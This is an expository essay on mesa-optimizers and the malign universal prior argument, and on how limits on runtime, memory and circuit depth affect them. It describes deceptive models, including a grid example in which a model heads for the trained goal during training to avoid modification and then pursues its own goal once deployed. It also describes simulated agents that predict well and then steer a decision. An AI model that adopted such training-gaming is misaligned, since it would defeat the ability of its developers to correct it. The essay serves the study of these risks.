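# How limits on computation change the theory of inner optimizers

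## Inner optimizers, priors and the four resources

An inner optimizer is a program or trained model that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that another search process selected because it did well at a task. The worrying case is when the program pursues something other than what the process selected for. Most of the well-known arguments that inner optimizers would be dangerous concern idealized learners, which can run any program for any length of time. Real learners have limited time, hardware and memory, so an argument that holds for idealized learners may fail for real ones.

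### Outer search and inner optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. This definition depends on what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because it is the result of a person's search and runs no search itself.

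The outer search is the process that does the selecting. It can be gradient descent (which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce error), Bayesian updating over a list of hypotheses, or a search for the smallest circuit that does a job. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer search the base optimizer. They call an inner optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from "mesa", which they give as the Greek for "below". They hoped to replace "optimization daemon", the term in older texts, because it came out of discussions of humans and evolution and has anthropomorphic connotations.

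Evolution is still the usual illustration. It selected organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, only run heuristics that evolution tuned in advance. Human brains plan, but they plan for food, resources and company, and hardly ever for the frequency of their own alleles. Someone who decides not to have children may be planning very competently and doing badly by evolution's measure.

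Evan Hubinger gave a machine-learning version in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In his example, a network is trained on small mazes and rewarded for reaching the end, which is marked with a green arrow. It is then deployed in larger mazes where the arrow sits somewhere in the middle. If the network learned to solve mazes but its goal is to reach the arrow, it will navigate competently to the arrow instead of the end. The two goals led to the same moves during training, so nobody could have distinguished them by watching the network. Which goal the network learns depends on the biases of the outer search, meaning the kinds of internal machinery it favors among models that score equally well. Limits on computation are one source of these biases.

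Why would an outer search land on a program that searches, when it could find a set of good habits instead? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and the outer search has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. A program that does $x$ bits of searching of its own at runtime costs $f(x)$ bits to find. The outer search spreads what is left over all $N$ situations, so each situation gets

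$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. One more bit of inner search is worth having as long as its price, $f'(x)$, is below $N$. If the price is 500 bits, the purchase pays in a world of a thousand situations and not in a world of a hundred. Diverse environments therefore favor inner optimizers. But there is a computational limit tucked away in the model, as Hubinger and colleagues note: $x$ can't exceed what the selected program has the computing power to do. With a tight enough limit, habits are all that remains.

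### The deceptive model

The arrow-seeking network's goal becomes apparent as soon as the mazes change. A deceptive model is harder to detect. It is an inner optimizer that performs well during selection only because this serves a different goal later. In the maze example, a deceptive network still aims for the arrow, but it predicts that training will alter it if it goes there, so it goes to the end of every maze until training is over.

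Hubinger and colleagues work through an example on a 3×3 grid. The outer search rewards reaching corner A, but the model's own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The first two of five episodes are training, and any visit to B during training permanently changes the model's goal to A. If the model goes to B immediately, it gets there only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can visit B in the remaining three. The best plan for the model's own goal is therefore to go to A during training and B afterwards.

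This works only if the model's goal extends past the next update of its parameters, the model has some idea of what the outer search is selecting for, and it expects the threat of modification to end at some point. In the grid example, the model already has all the facts. A real model would have to work them out and then keep checking for the right moment, which takes computation.

### Priors and description length

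For a Bayesian learner, the biases of the outer search are in the prior, which is the weight the learner gives each hypothesis before it sees data. As data comes in, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, and it predicts with the weighted average. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the bound that makes this method attractive. Suppose a predictor's loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits whenever it gave probability $q$ to the bit that came up. Then on any sequence, the weighted average's total loss exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits, where $w$ is the hypothesis's starting weight. For a hypothesis with a starting weight of one in a million, the excess is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

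The priors that matter most here depend on description length, which is the number of bits it takes to write a program down. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, compares two long strings. One is "01" repeated a million times, and a program for it is hardly longer than that description. The other has no pattern, and the shortest program that prints it is more or less the word "print" followed by the whole string. Patternless strings are the norm. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than a quarter that many programs shorter than $n-2$ bits, so for over three quarters of all strings no program saves more than two bits. The exact count depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant, because any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other. (The constant is harmless for very long strings. For one particular string,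 as Sterkenburg warns, it can be anything.)

The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, weights every program by 2 to the power of minus its description length. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), a string $x$ gets the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x^*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal machine (one that can run any program), $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with $x$. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then $M(x1)/M(x)$. This amounts to striking out every program that has already printed a wrong bit and letting the rest vote with their original weights. Bédard pictures a monkey at a computer instead of a typewriter: random keystrokes make up a program, and the weight of a string is the chance that the program produces it.

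The Solomonoff prior weights programs by their length and ignores their runtime. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight, but one that takes $10^{100}$ times as long as another of the same length gets equal weight. The malign prior argument, that agents inside some short but enormously slow programs could steer the predictions, relies on this lack of a runtime penalty.

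No computer can evaluate $M$. One obstacle is that evaluating it requires knowing which programs will print $x$, and a program that has printed nothing for a million years might still print it. Bédard proves a closely related fact, that no routine can compute the length of the shortest program for every string. If one could, we could write a program that uses the routine to check all strings in order until it finds one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, and then prints that string. This program needs to contain only the routine, the number one million and a little connecting code, say ten thousand bits altogether. It would then be a shorter program for the string than the shortest one, which is a contradiction.

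Sterkenburg presents another argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and is more damaging because it also covers every computable substitute. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns to predict it. The Solomonoff prior eventually learns every computable sequence, so no computable predictor can match it.

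Approximating $M$ doesn't get around this. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of $M$ toward its true value, but a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates and can get worse before it converges. The forecaster has to stop eventually and give a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails on Putnam's sequence.

### The four resources

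Runtime is the number of elementary steps a program takes when it runs them one at a time. Memory is the amount it has to store at once. The other two resources, size and depth, are properties of circuits. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a circuit as a graph of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that never loop back. Circuit size is the number of gates. Circuit depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, meaning the longest chain of gates that must run one after another.

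The obvious way to add up a list of 1,024 numbers is to keep a running total. This takes 1,023 additions, each of which has to wait for the one before, and requires remembering only the total and the place in the list. As a circuit, it has 1,023 gates in a single chain. Another way is to add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 512 + 256 + … + 1 additions, which is again 1,023, but the longest chain is only ten gates, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. However, all 512 results of the first round have to be stored before the second round begins. The pairwise method therefore has the same size as the running total, about a hundredth of the depth, and roughly 500 times the memory, and it is no faster on a machine with one processor.

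A lookup table is the extreme case of trading size for depth. It stores the right answer for every possible input, so one exists for any function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that its depth need only be about the number of input bits, however long the natural computation is. Its size, however, is exponential in that number. With 32-bit entries, the list above would need a table of $2^{32{,}768}$ rows. A table wouldn't reduce the depth needed for addition, but it would for a computation that takes trillions of steps. To rule such tables out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a neural network as that of the shallowest equivalent circuit whose size is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count.

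Description length is separate from all four resources. A program that adds up a list is a couple of lines long whether the list has ten entries or a billion, because it can reuse the same lines in a loop. A circuit can't loop, so it needs a new gate for every addition. This is why theorists who ask whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive treat the question as one about fast programs, not short ones. Gate count is an imperfect measure of speed, though, because it includes work done in parallel, which doesn't add to depth.

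### Penalties, cut-offs and fixed architectures

There are three ways to bound a resource, and they treat the same program quite differently. For example, two programs might fit the data equally well, but one is 100 bits long and takes $2^{40}$ steps (about a trillion), while the other is 130 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps (about a thousand). The Solomonoff prior gives the slow program about a billion times as much weight as the fast one.

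A penalty in the prior, as in speed priors, lowers a program's weight as it uses more of the resource. If every doubling of runtime halves a program's weight, the slow program and the fast one both drop to $2^{-140}$ and tie. A penalty never excludes a program outright, so a slow program can still win if it is short enough or predicts well enough.

A hard cut-off excludes every program that exceeds the limit and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. With a limit of $2^{30}$ steps, the slow program is excluded, while the fast one keeps its full weight of $2^{-130}$, as would a 130-bit program that finished just under the limit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a related method that searches for the shortest program that prints a string, stops after a fixed time, and bases the prior on the shortest one found. As the search time goes to infinity, this recovers the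 unbounded description length. Cut-off induction is Solomonoff-style prediction with a fixed maximum on both the length and the runtime of programs.

In a fixed architecture, the limit on computation is built in. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, puts every token (a word or piece of a word) through the same number of layers, whether the problem is easy or hard. Two 2026 papers tie the serial computation available between tokens to the number of layers. One of them, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models at the longest input each accepts: 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. If one program step takes about one gate of depth, a chain of a thousand steps fits within these bounds, but a chain of a trillion doesn't, unless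 some much shallower route leads to the same answer.

However, a fixed architecture doesn't directly penalize computation time within its limit. A computation that needs half the layers scores no better than an equally accurate one that needs them all, and extra computation lowers the score only if it displaces useful work. The limit also applies to each token separately. When a model writes out its reasoning and reads it back, each token starts a new pass through the layers, so the total chain of computation can grow with the text. Opaque serial depth therefore measures the longest chain of sequential computation a model can do without passing through readable text or another interpretable step.

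### Why theorists began with unlimited learners

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argues for studying learners with no limits, even though every real learner has them. One way to find out which training biases lead to safe models is to experiment on current systems, varying the regularization (the pressure toward simpler models, for instance) and checking what goals the models end up with. But some behavior may appear only in systems far more capable than those in the laboratory. The other way is to ask what happens in the limit of perfect capability, which misses behavior that appears only when capabilities are weaker. Hubinger wanted to use both approaches, and the essay takes the theoretical one.

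There is also a short argument for expecting inner optimizers if computation is unlimited. Many short programs combine a very simple goal with a search that can use vast amounts of computation. Hubinger argues that the simplest program that solves a complex enough task is likely to be one of these. Many of them would further their goals by being selected, so they will do well in training, and most simple goals are not the one the designers intended. This argument ranks programs by description length alone. If computation is limited, it is not obvious that the short program would be selected, or even that it could do the task. Hubinger says in a footnote that the example does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier guessed that penalizing description length should favor inner optimizers and that penalizing runtime should work against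 them.

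## The malign prior argument with unlimited computation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the Solomonoff prior is malign. He claimed that some of its short programs contain agents, and that these agents have enough weight to steer the predictions on purpose. The argument concerns a predictor that can evaluate the prior exactly. The agents are inner optimizers that behave like deceptive models, and Bayesian updating is the outer search that selects them. People have disputed the argument ever since, and LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

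An early post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes a situation where this would matter. People build a predictor that uses the prior, feed it bits from a sensor, and ask it to predict the next bits, which will come from a human who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. The people outside act on the prediction without waiting for the human to finish, so whoever controls the prediction can influence what they do.

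### The argument in five steps

The shortest program for a task may do it indirectly. Mark Xu (2020) illustrates this in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with an invented language, python^10, which works like ordinary Python except that every letter or digit outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. So the shortest version of nearly any long program in python^10 is an ordinary Python program in quotation marks, run with exec, which takes forty characters to write. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

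In Christiano's argument, the detour runs through another universe. It has five steps, and the first four use free computation.

1. Short programs simulate whole universes. Suppose the predictor has to guess what a person will type. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. Xu thinks the last may well be the shortest, because the early universe is easier to describe than a room with a person in it, although the program then needs extra bits to pick out the person. It is also by far the slowest, but its runtime costs it no weight.

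2. Some of these universes contain agents. Nobody has to write the agents into the program. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbors, takes only a few bytes to specify. Xu expects evolution to produce agents in many universes with laws this simple, and expects the agents to spread and take control of more and more of their surroundings. All of this takes time, which costs no bits.

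3. The agents work out which outputs matter. They discover that their physics is simple and infer that what they do affects the Solomonoff prior. Then they consider where a program might read its output from their universe. In the Game of Life, it could be one particular cell, sampled at regular intervals. The agents can't see the output channel, but they can write to many likely places at once, and the places with the shortest descriptions have the most weight. They also simulate other universes, looking for anyone who bases decisions on the prior. The user of the prior gets all this computation for free. The agents have to do it with the resources of their own universe, and nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that they could compute what they need.

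4. The agents predict well. They send the same bits that the user's sensor records, which means simulating the user's world in enough detail to know them. Other programs drop out whenever they get a bit wrong, so the agents' share of the total weight grows.

5. The agents bias a decision. When the important prediction comes up, they send whatever continuation suits them. In the sealed-room case, they would substitute their own conclusions for the human's. Xu's example is a user who asks what program to write and run next. The agents could answer with a program that serves their values, or even one that recreates them in the user's world. Once the user sees the true bits, the agents' program loses its weight, but the user may already have acted. This step needs no computation beyond what the agents have already done.

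Christiano (2018) wrote in *Open question* that he was "pretty convinced" that inner optimizers (he called them daemons) are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and that intuitively the cause is "too much compute". The steps of the argument support this, since a program can replace a much longer description only because it is allowed to run long enough for a civilization to develop inside it.

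### Xu's bit estimates

Unlimited computation makes such programs possible, but their weight depends on their length. Xu estimates the length for a Game of Life universe. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have specified the game's rules in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses 6 because the agents can concentrate on users whose language can describe their universe in little code. The starting state, an 8×8 block of cells at one bit each, takes 8 bytes, and an instruction such as "read this cell every so many ticks" takes about 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

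The estimate for the starting state is the weakest of these. A ten-cell pattern can grow forever, and a twelve-cell pattern copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Neither pattern is close to intelligent life, and nobody knows whether any of the $2^{64}$ possible blocks leads to it.

Xu compares the 16 bytes with the data the predictor will have seen before someone uses it for an important decision. The data must reflect that the user has the Solomonoff prior, which version they have, and that the decision is important. Xu estimates that this takes at least a megabyte, about a million bytes, and infers that every remaining candidate program is at least that long. Describing a universe with agents would then take up at most a thousandth of the program. The rest could specify further details that make the agents likely to care about this decision.

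Xu concedes that this reasoning is backwards in places. It also proves less than it seems to, because a megabyte of data can come from a far shorter program, as a million repetitions of "01" can. An honest program, meaning one with no agents trying to influence anyone, can also simulate a simple universe in just as few bits. The agents' program outweighs the honest ones only if it is shorter than the shortest honest program that predicts the same data.

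### The anthropic update

The agents have a clear advantage over an honest program because they can choose whom to predict. An honest program that simulates our universe and reads off a sensor has to single out that sensor from everything else in the universe. The agents consider only data that someone feeds into the Solomonoff prior, and only if that person's version of the prior gives the agents' universe a large weight. (Versions differ because description length depends on the programming language.) In this narrowing, called the anthropic update, the agents assume they influence someone and concentrate on the users for whom that would be true.

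Suppose the output channels that the agents control have a total weight of $W$, and the agents devote a share $q(s)$ of them to predicting the data stream $s$. Their contribution to the weight of that stream is then

$$W \cdot q(s).$$

The shares can't add up to more than one, so dropping some streams leaves more for the others. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors the agents. Ignoring the rest multiplies $q(s)$ by a million to a billion, or 20 to 30 bits of description length. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, that adds another 10 bits. Xu concludes that agents quite likely control a non-trivial part of the prior once we condition on such a decision. But these guesses aren't based on data, and an error of ten bits changes the agents' weight by a factor of about a thousand.

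An honest program could make the same update with an instruction something like "list the data streams that matter to users of this prior, pick one, and continue it truthfully". It would gain the 30 or 40 bits without containing any agents. Christiano answers that writing out a definition of the prior inside a program usually takes far more bits than specifying a simple universe whose inhabitants arrive at the definition themselves. Here again, computation replaces description length. If he is wrong about the relative lengths, the honest program gets more weight in the prior. Nobody has written out either program to check.

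Xu also considers a countermeasure in which the user lets very precise historical data decide which version of the prior to use. Agents who couldn't simulate that history exactly wouldn't know which version to expect, so no single civilization could count on being favored. The countermeasure fails if some universe has enough computing power to simulate the history, or if civilizations in different universes can coordinate to share the influence.

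### A simulated copy against the real world

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares the competing programs more carefully. Predictoria is the universe where someone uses the prior. Adversaria is another simple universe, whose inhabitants want to influence Predictoria acausally, meaning only through Predictoria's reasoning about them. They run copies of Predictoria up to some important decision and then change what happens next. An observer who has seen only the data up to that decision can't tell a copy from the original.

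Wyeth quotes a formula from Wei Dai, who had replied to an earlier rebuttal of Wyeth's. Dai assumes for simplicity that both universes are deterministic and have the same laws $P$, but may start differently. Write $K(a \mid b)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ when given $b$. The program for the real Predictoria then has length

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_{\text{Pred}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer}_{\text{Pred}} \mid \ldots)$$

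and the program for a simulated copy has length

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_{\text{Adv}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer}_{\text{sim}} \mid \ldots)$$

where the dots stand for everything specified so far, and the pointer says where in the universe to find the data. The laws cancel. If the two starting states are about equally simple, only the pointers are left to compare. The simulators, their machinery and their plan to intervene appear nowhere in the second formula, because all of it comes from running the laws forward. That is where the free computation goes in.

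Dai adds that Adversaria could run a trillion copies, whose combined weight would overwhelm the original. But the number of copies matters less than it appears to. If the copies are otherwise alike, specifying which one to read takes about 40 bits, and a trillion programs that are each 40 bits longer have about the same total weight as one program without those bits. A reply under Wyeth's post also argues that a trillion simulations don't get a trillion times the weight of one. Dai was also relying on large numbers to make up for the many civilizations that never build such simulations, whether by choice or because they can't.

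### A predictor that does not expect to run on a computer

Wyeth at first rejected the argument at this point, for two reasons. Adversaria's pointer also has to specify the right planet, so it seemed to have no advantage. And if sound reasoning gives serious weight to being in a simulation, then we should too, and doing so would not mean we were under attack. Conversations with other researchers, Sam Eisenstat in particular, changed Wyeth's mind, because the Solomonoff prior contains no assumption that something is computing it. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so an honest program has to use bits to specify that the sensor belongs to a thinking being. The simulators copy only worlds with decision makers in them, so their program gets most of that information without using extra bits.

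An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. It ignores the laws of our own universe, since both programs need them. Suppose our universe has $2^{200}$ places from which a program could read data, and $2^{40}$ of them feed a predictor. The honest pointer takes 200 bits. If Adversaria's laws, starting state and output channel take 120 bits, and picking one predictor to simulate takes 40, the simulation takes 160 bits and gets about a trillion times the honest program's weight. If the prior instead assumed that the data feeds a predictor, the honest pointer would need only 40 bits, and the simulation would be 120 bits longer. People are in this second position because we know that whoever reasons about our universe is part of it, so we would favor the honest program given the same data that leads the original prior to favor the simulation.

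Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, presents the argument as a fable. Wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence, the Holy One, to save their world. It learns the laws of that world quickly, but the laws don't explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a clump of water. It then realizes that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate this world from the Holy One's point of view. The simulation hypothesis doesn't explain the laws especially well, but it does explain the point of view, so the being starts to serve its supposed simulators.

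Kosoy calls a predictor cartesian if its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Each hypothesis then needs a bridge rule for how the physics produces those observations, and malign hypotheses get more weight because their bridge rules are shorter. This diagnosis differs from Christiano's. Kosoy thinks the details of Solomonoff induction hardly matter, and that any cartesian predictor is open to the attack if it favors simple explanations and can reason well enough about other universes.

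Wyeth also finds a limit to the advantage. An honest program could run Adversaria as an example of what intelligence looks like, then search the real universe for more of it. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so pointing to an example there should take few bits. If it takes 10 in the invented case, the honest program needs 120 + 10 + 40 = 170 bits, only 10 more than the simulation. Wyeth concludes that Adversaria doesn't drastically beat the alternatives. However, a lead of 10 bits still gives the simulation about a thousand times the weight, so the limit is reassuring only if pointing to the example takes very few bits.

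### Objections that do not depend on resources

A malign program doesn't need to contain an instruction to cheat. It can specify only a universe, and the agents in it decide for themselves to predict well and cheat later. This is Xu's reply to the objection that malign behavior makes a program longer. The objection is right if a programmer writes the cheating in. A program that predicts correctly for a trillion bits and then cheats would then need everything in the honest program, plus an instruction to cheat and about 40 bits to specify when. Under Xu's account, extra bits are still needed if few civilizations would decide to cheat this way. If one in a thousand would, that adds 10 bits, and Christiano thinks the argument still works with that addition.

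Another objection is that the agents arrive too late. The simplest way to read a Game of Life universe is to sample a cell starting at the first tick, long before anyone could control it. Xu relays Christiano's answer that benign programs have the same problem, because a program that predicts what someone types today must also start reading at a late and specific time. Large round numbers also have short descriptions, so "start at tick $10^{100}$" takes only slightly more description than "start at tick 0", and agents who control their universe by then can be ready for it.

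Rival agents might also cancel each other out. Agents in different universes want different things, so they may push a decision in opposite directions, and if they all realize this, they may not bother. Xu gives three replies. First, a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest universe whose agents care about the decision may dominate. If the next one needs 20 more bits, it has about a millionth of the weight. Second, few universes may contain agents who care about any given decision. Third, a hundred equally strong rivals could each act with a probability of 1%, so that each gets a hundredth of the influence on average, provided none of them cheats by acting more often. I would add that cancellation protects the user only if the agents stay away. If they hold most of the weight and push equally hard for 0 and for 1, the user gets a prediction no better than a coin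 toss, even when an honest program would have given the right answer.

A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests a solution from decision theory. Simulators copy a predictor only if they expect to influence it, so they should have no reason to copy one that would never give in to them. Another commenter replies that a decision needs a model of the situation, and that the model comes from the prior. To the predictor, a malign hypothesis looks like an ordinary belief about what will happen next, rather than a threat it could refuse on principle.

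### Why the predictor slowly learns

The simulations need not lose weight if the real world keeps following its usual laws, even though each intervention that fails to happen counts against a simulation that predicted it. Dai points out that the simulators can abandon a copy once they have intervened in it and start a new one from the current state of the untouched Predictoria. There is then always a fresh set of copies that match all the data so far.

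Wyeth answers that a full description of a simulation must specify when the intervention happens. Few moments have descriptions short enough to get much weight. Fewer than $2^{21}$ moments, about two million, have descriptions of 20 bits or less. In a stream of a trillion moments, that is at most one in roughly half a million. These moments therefore become rarer over time, and as they pass without an intervention, the predictor learns that it is not in a simulation of this kind.

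The learning is slow, however. There are always more simple moments ahead, because even very large round numbers have short descriptions. Wyeth accepts that fear of Adversaria could affect Predictoria for many years, especially around important decisions, when it would do the most harm. A reply under the post points out that threats may also stay effective longer than promises. A predictor that complies with the simulators will notice if a promised reward doesn't come, but it never finds out whether they would have carried out a threat.

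### What Adversaria would need

Wyeth lists the conditions that Adversaria would have to meet:

- Its laws and starting state must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program has to spell out what intelligence is, it might as well use that description to point to the real predictor.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. (Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski. It sits awkwardly with Xu's claim that late times are cheap, which holds only for late times that happen to have short descriptions.)
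- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need a lot of computing power for the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with similar civilizations in other universes, which is hard if none of them can compute the prior that they are all trying to influence.

Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, because otherwise Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

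Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but thinks that even if every condition holds, Adversaria starts with no great advantage and loses weight over time. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Xu is more worried about the prior itself, but says the problem may not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute.

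## The same argument when the predictor must be computable

The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so any real predictor has to use a computable substitute. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that the malign prior argument fails for such a substitute, because the agents inside the programs would have to understand one prior and influence another.

### Influence over one prior, knowledge of another

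In Christiano's argument, the agents search other universes for someone who is about to base an important decision on the Solomonoff prior. nostalgebraist points out that the agents live inside a program, so they can simulate only computable universes. Nobody in a computable universe can evaluate the true prior, so the best the agents can find is someone who uses a substitute.

The agents influence the true prior because it includes every program, including theirs. But they can't work out which outputs would serve their goals, since that means predicting what a user of the true prior would do. If the prior is replaced with a computable substitute, the agents can simulate its users and see which outputs would help, but nothing guarantees that their own program has any weight in the substitute.

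nostalgebraist expects it to have very little. People will adopt a substitute only if it gives good answers at an acceptable cost. It has to return an answer in finite time, which already excludes the slowest programs. A sensible designer would go further and favor fast programs even among the affordable ones, so that a user who runs short of time and drops the low-weight programs mostly drops slow ones. The agents' program would do badly under such a rule, since it has to simulate all the galaxies that have nothing to do with the prediction.

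One commenter in the debate goes further and points out that such programs contribute exactly zero to any approximation we could run, because we would never finish running one. Only a user in a universe with vastly more computing power could be misled by them. Another commenter estimates how many programs anyone could ever test. If testing one took a single atom one Planck time (about $10^{-43}$ seconds), the universe could test roughly $2^{800}$ programs before its heat death, which covers programs of up to about 800 bits. Xu's guess for a universe with agents was 128 bits, well within that range. But the estimate gives each program only one Planck time to run, so the agents are excluded by their runtime rather than their length.

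The same limit also excludes honest programs. A commenter under Wyeth's post notes that a cut-off on runtime will usually rule out our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it is so inefficient. With both simulated universes excluded, the remaining hypotheses must predict by shortcuts, and the argument depends on whether a malign hypothesis can have a good one.

### A simulation that never catches up

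If the substitute does give the agents' program some weight, the agents have another problem, because the universe they simulate contains a predictor that runs their own program. That program contains copies of the agents, who simulate the user, whose predictor runs the program again, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, since each has to simulate much more than the next level down.

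Suppose that advancing the copy by one tick takes a thousand ticks of the original (an invented figure). When the agents reach tick $10^{12}$ in their own universe, the copy is at tick $10^9$, and the copy's copy is at tick $10^6$. If the user reads the program's output at tick $10^{12}$, the agents won't see this in their simulation until tick $10^{15}$, when it is too late to change what they sent.

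nostalgebraist allows that the agents might get ahead of the simulation by reasoning about the user instead of running every step. That would be easy enough for finding the output channel, since a channel that the user has read once will probably be read again. It would be much harder to decide what to send. The agents would have to forecast the user's world, and what they want from it, over an enormous stretch of time.

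Several commenters think this kind of reasoning is all the argument ever needed. One compares it to a puzzle in which several people have to find the volume of a pyramid. One person knows the height and some of the angles, another knows the areas of all the faces. Anyone good at geometry can work out which of the others will find the exact answer, without modeling how they think. Agents might similarly work out where a contest between programs will end without running it. The commenter calls this speculative and says that everyone in the puzzle must be perfect at geometry. Otherwise we would have to predict their mistakes, which depend on messy details. A predictor with limited computation does make mistakes, and the agents would presumably want to exploit them.

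### Gillen's reply

Nostalgebraist thinks both problems reflect a general difficulty with steering a search from the inside. If one program understood the whole search well enough to steer it, the user could delete the other programs and just ask that one, so the search would be unnecessary. The malign prior argument therefore needs a gap between the computing power it takes to use the prior and the power it takes to understand it well enough to control it.

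Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that such gaps are everywhere, because almost any problem, including predicting the next bit, has algorithms of very different efficiency. A malign hypothesis only has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it. For example, a predictor that divides its time equally among a million programs spends almost all of it on bad ones. A program that reasons well could predict better than the others with its millionth of the time, and it might also work out how the predictor uses the rest.

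Gillen's own example is one of ten experts whom a government has recruited to advise on a decision. The expert can guess how the government will choose whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. Another commenter objected that the other nine can reason the same way. Gillen answered that this makes it a game in which everyone moves at once, which people can play well or badly even though each player has to think about the others.

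Gillen accepts that the problem would disappear if a predictor used its computation with maximal efficiency, because no program inside it could then predict better than the alternatives by being cleverer. The predictors people build are rarely that efficient. A commenter in a related discussion calls running a hypothesis much smarter than oneself a terrible use of resources. Deleting the hypothesis doesn't help, because that weakens the predictor. On this view, the danger depends on how much computation the outer search wastes.

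Gillen also denies that practical predictors must favor fast programs, because physicists accept theories that would take absurdly long to simulate exactly. Commenters on Wyeth's post had the same disagreement. One argued that scientists rely on approximations to make such theories fast enough to use. Another replied that when we compare theories, we count the complexity of the theory and ignore that of the approximations. Both seem right about science. However, a program inside a bounded predictor has to produce its prediction in time, so a slow theory can remain a candidate only if it comes with a fast approximation.

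### Whether small errors stay small

Gillen defends idealized models more generally. Computer scientists can learn a lot about an algorithm's real performance from its worst-case runtime, once they know where the worst case is misleading. In the same way, a theorist could assume that the agents compute the true prior exactly, and correct for the agents' errors later.

nostalgebraist answers that this works for some problems and fails badly for others. In a regular perturbation problem, a small extra term changes the answer slightly. The equation

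$$x^2 + \varepsilon x - 1 = 0$$

has the solutions $1$ and $-1$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero, and about $0.995$ and $-1.005$ when $\varepsilon$ is $0.01$. In a singular perturbation problem, the extra term changes what kind of answer there is. The equation

$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$$

has only the solution $1$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero. When $\varepsilon$ is $0.01$ it has two, at about $0.99$ and $-101$, and the second moves further away as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. nostalgebraist's example is the boundary layer, a thin region of distinct flow next to the surface of a wing. It takes up hardly any space, but a model without it gets the interaction between the wing and the air wrong.

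The malign prior looks singular to nostalgebraist because it refers to itself. If the agents have exact access to the prior, the prior in their calculations is the same as the one outside, and we need to analyze it only once. If they have an approximation, it contains other agents with a coarser approximation, which contains agents with a still coarser one, and so on. What happens at each level determines what the next level up observes, so we need to know how errors change across the whole series. If the error doubled at each level, an error of one part in a million would grow to about 100% after 20 levels. If it halved, we could ignore it. nostalgebraist doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

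The error may also not start out small, because no single program can approximate the Solomonoff prior as closely as we like. If we give every program exact access to the prior, the weighted sum over these programs is no longer the Solomonoff prior.

Gillen agreed that this was the crux and would give up the argument if the problem turned out to be singular, but thinks it is probably regular, because self-referential problems often tolerate cruder models at deeper levels. For example, a chess program that uses Monte Carlo tree search has to model an opponent who is modeling it, yet it plays quite well even if it treats moves further down the tree as random. The comparison is limited because a chess program can play well with only a rough estimate of who is winning, whereas the agents have to match the user's data closely, and each confident mistake reduces their weight.

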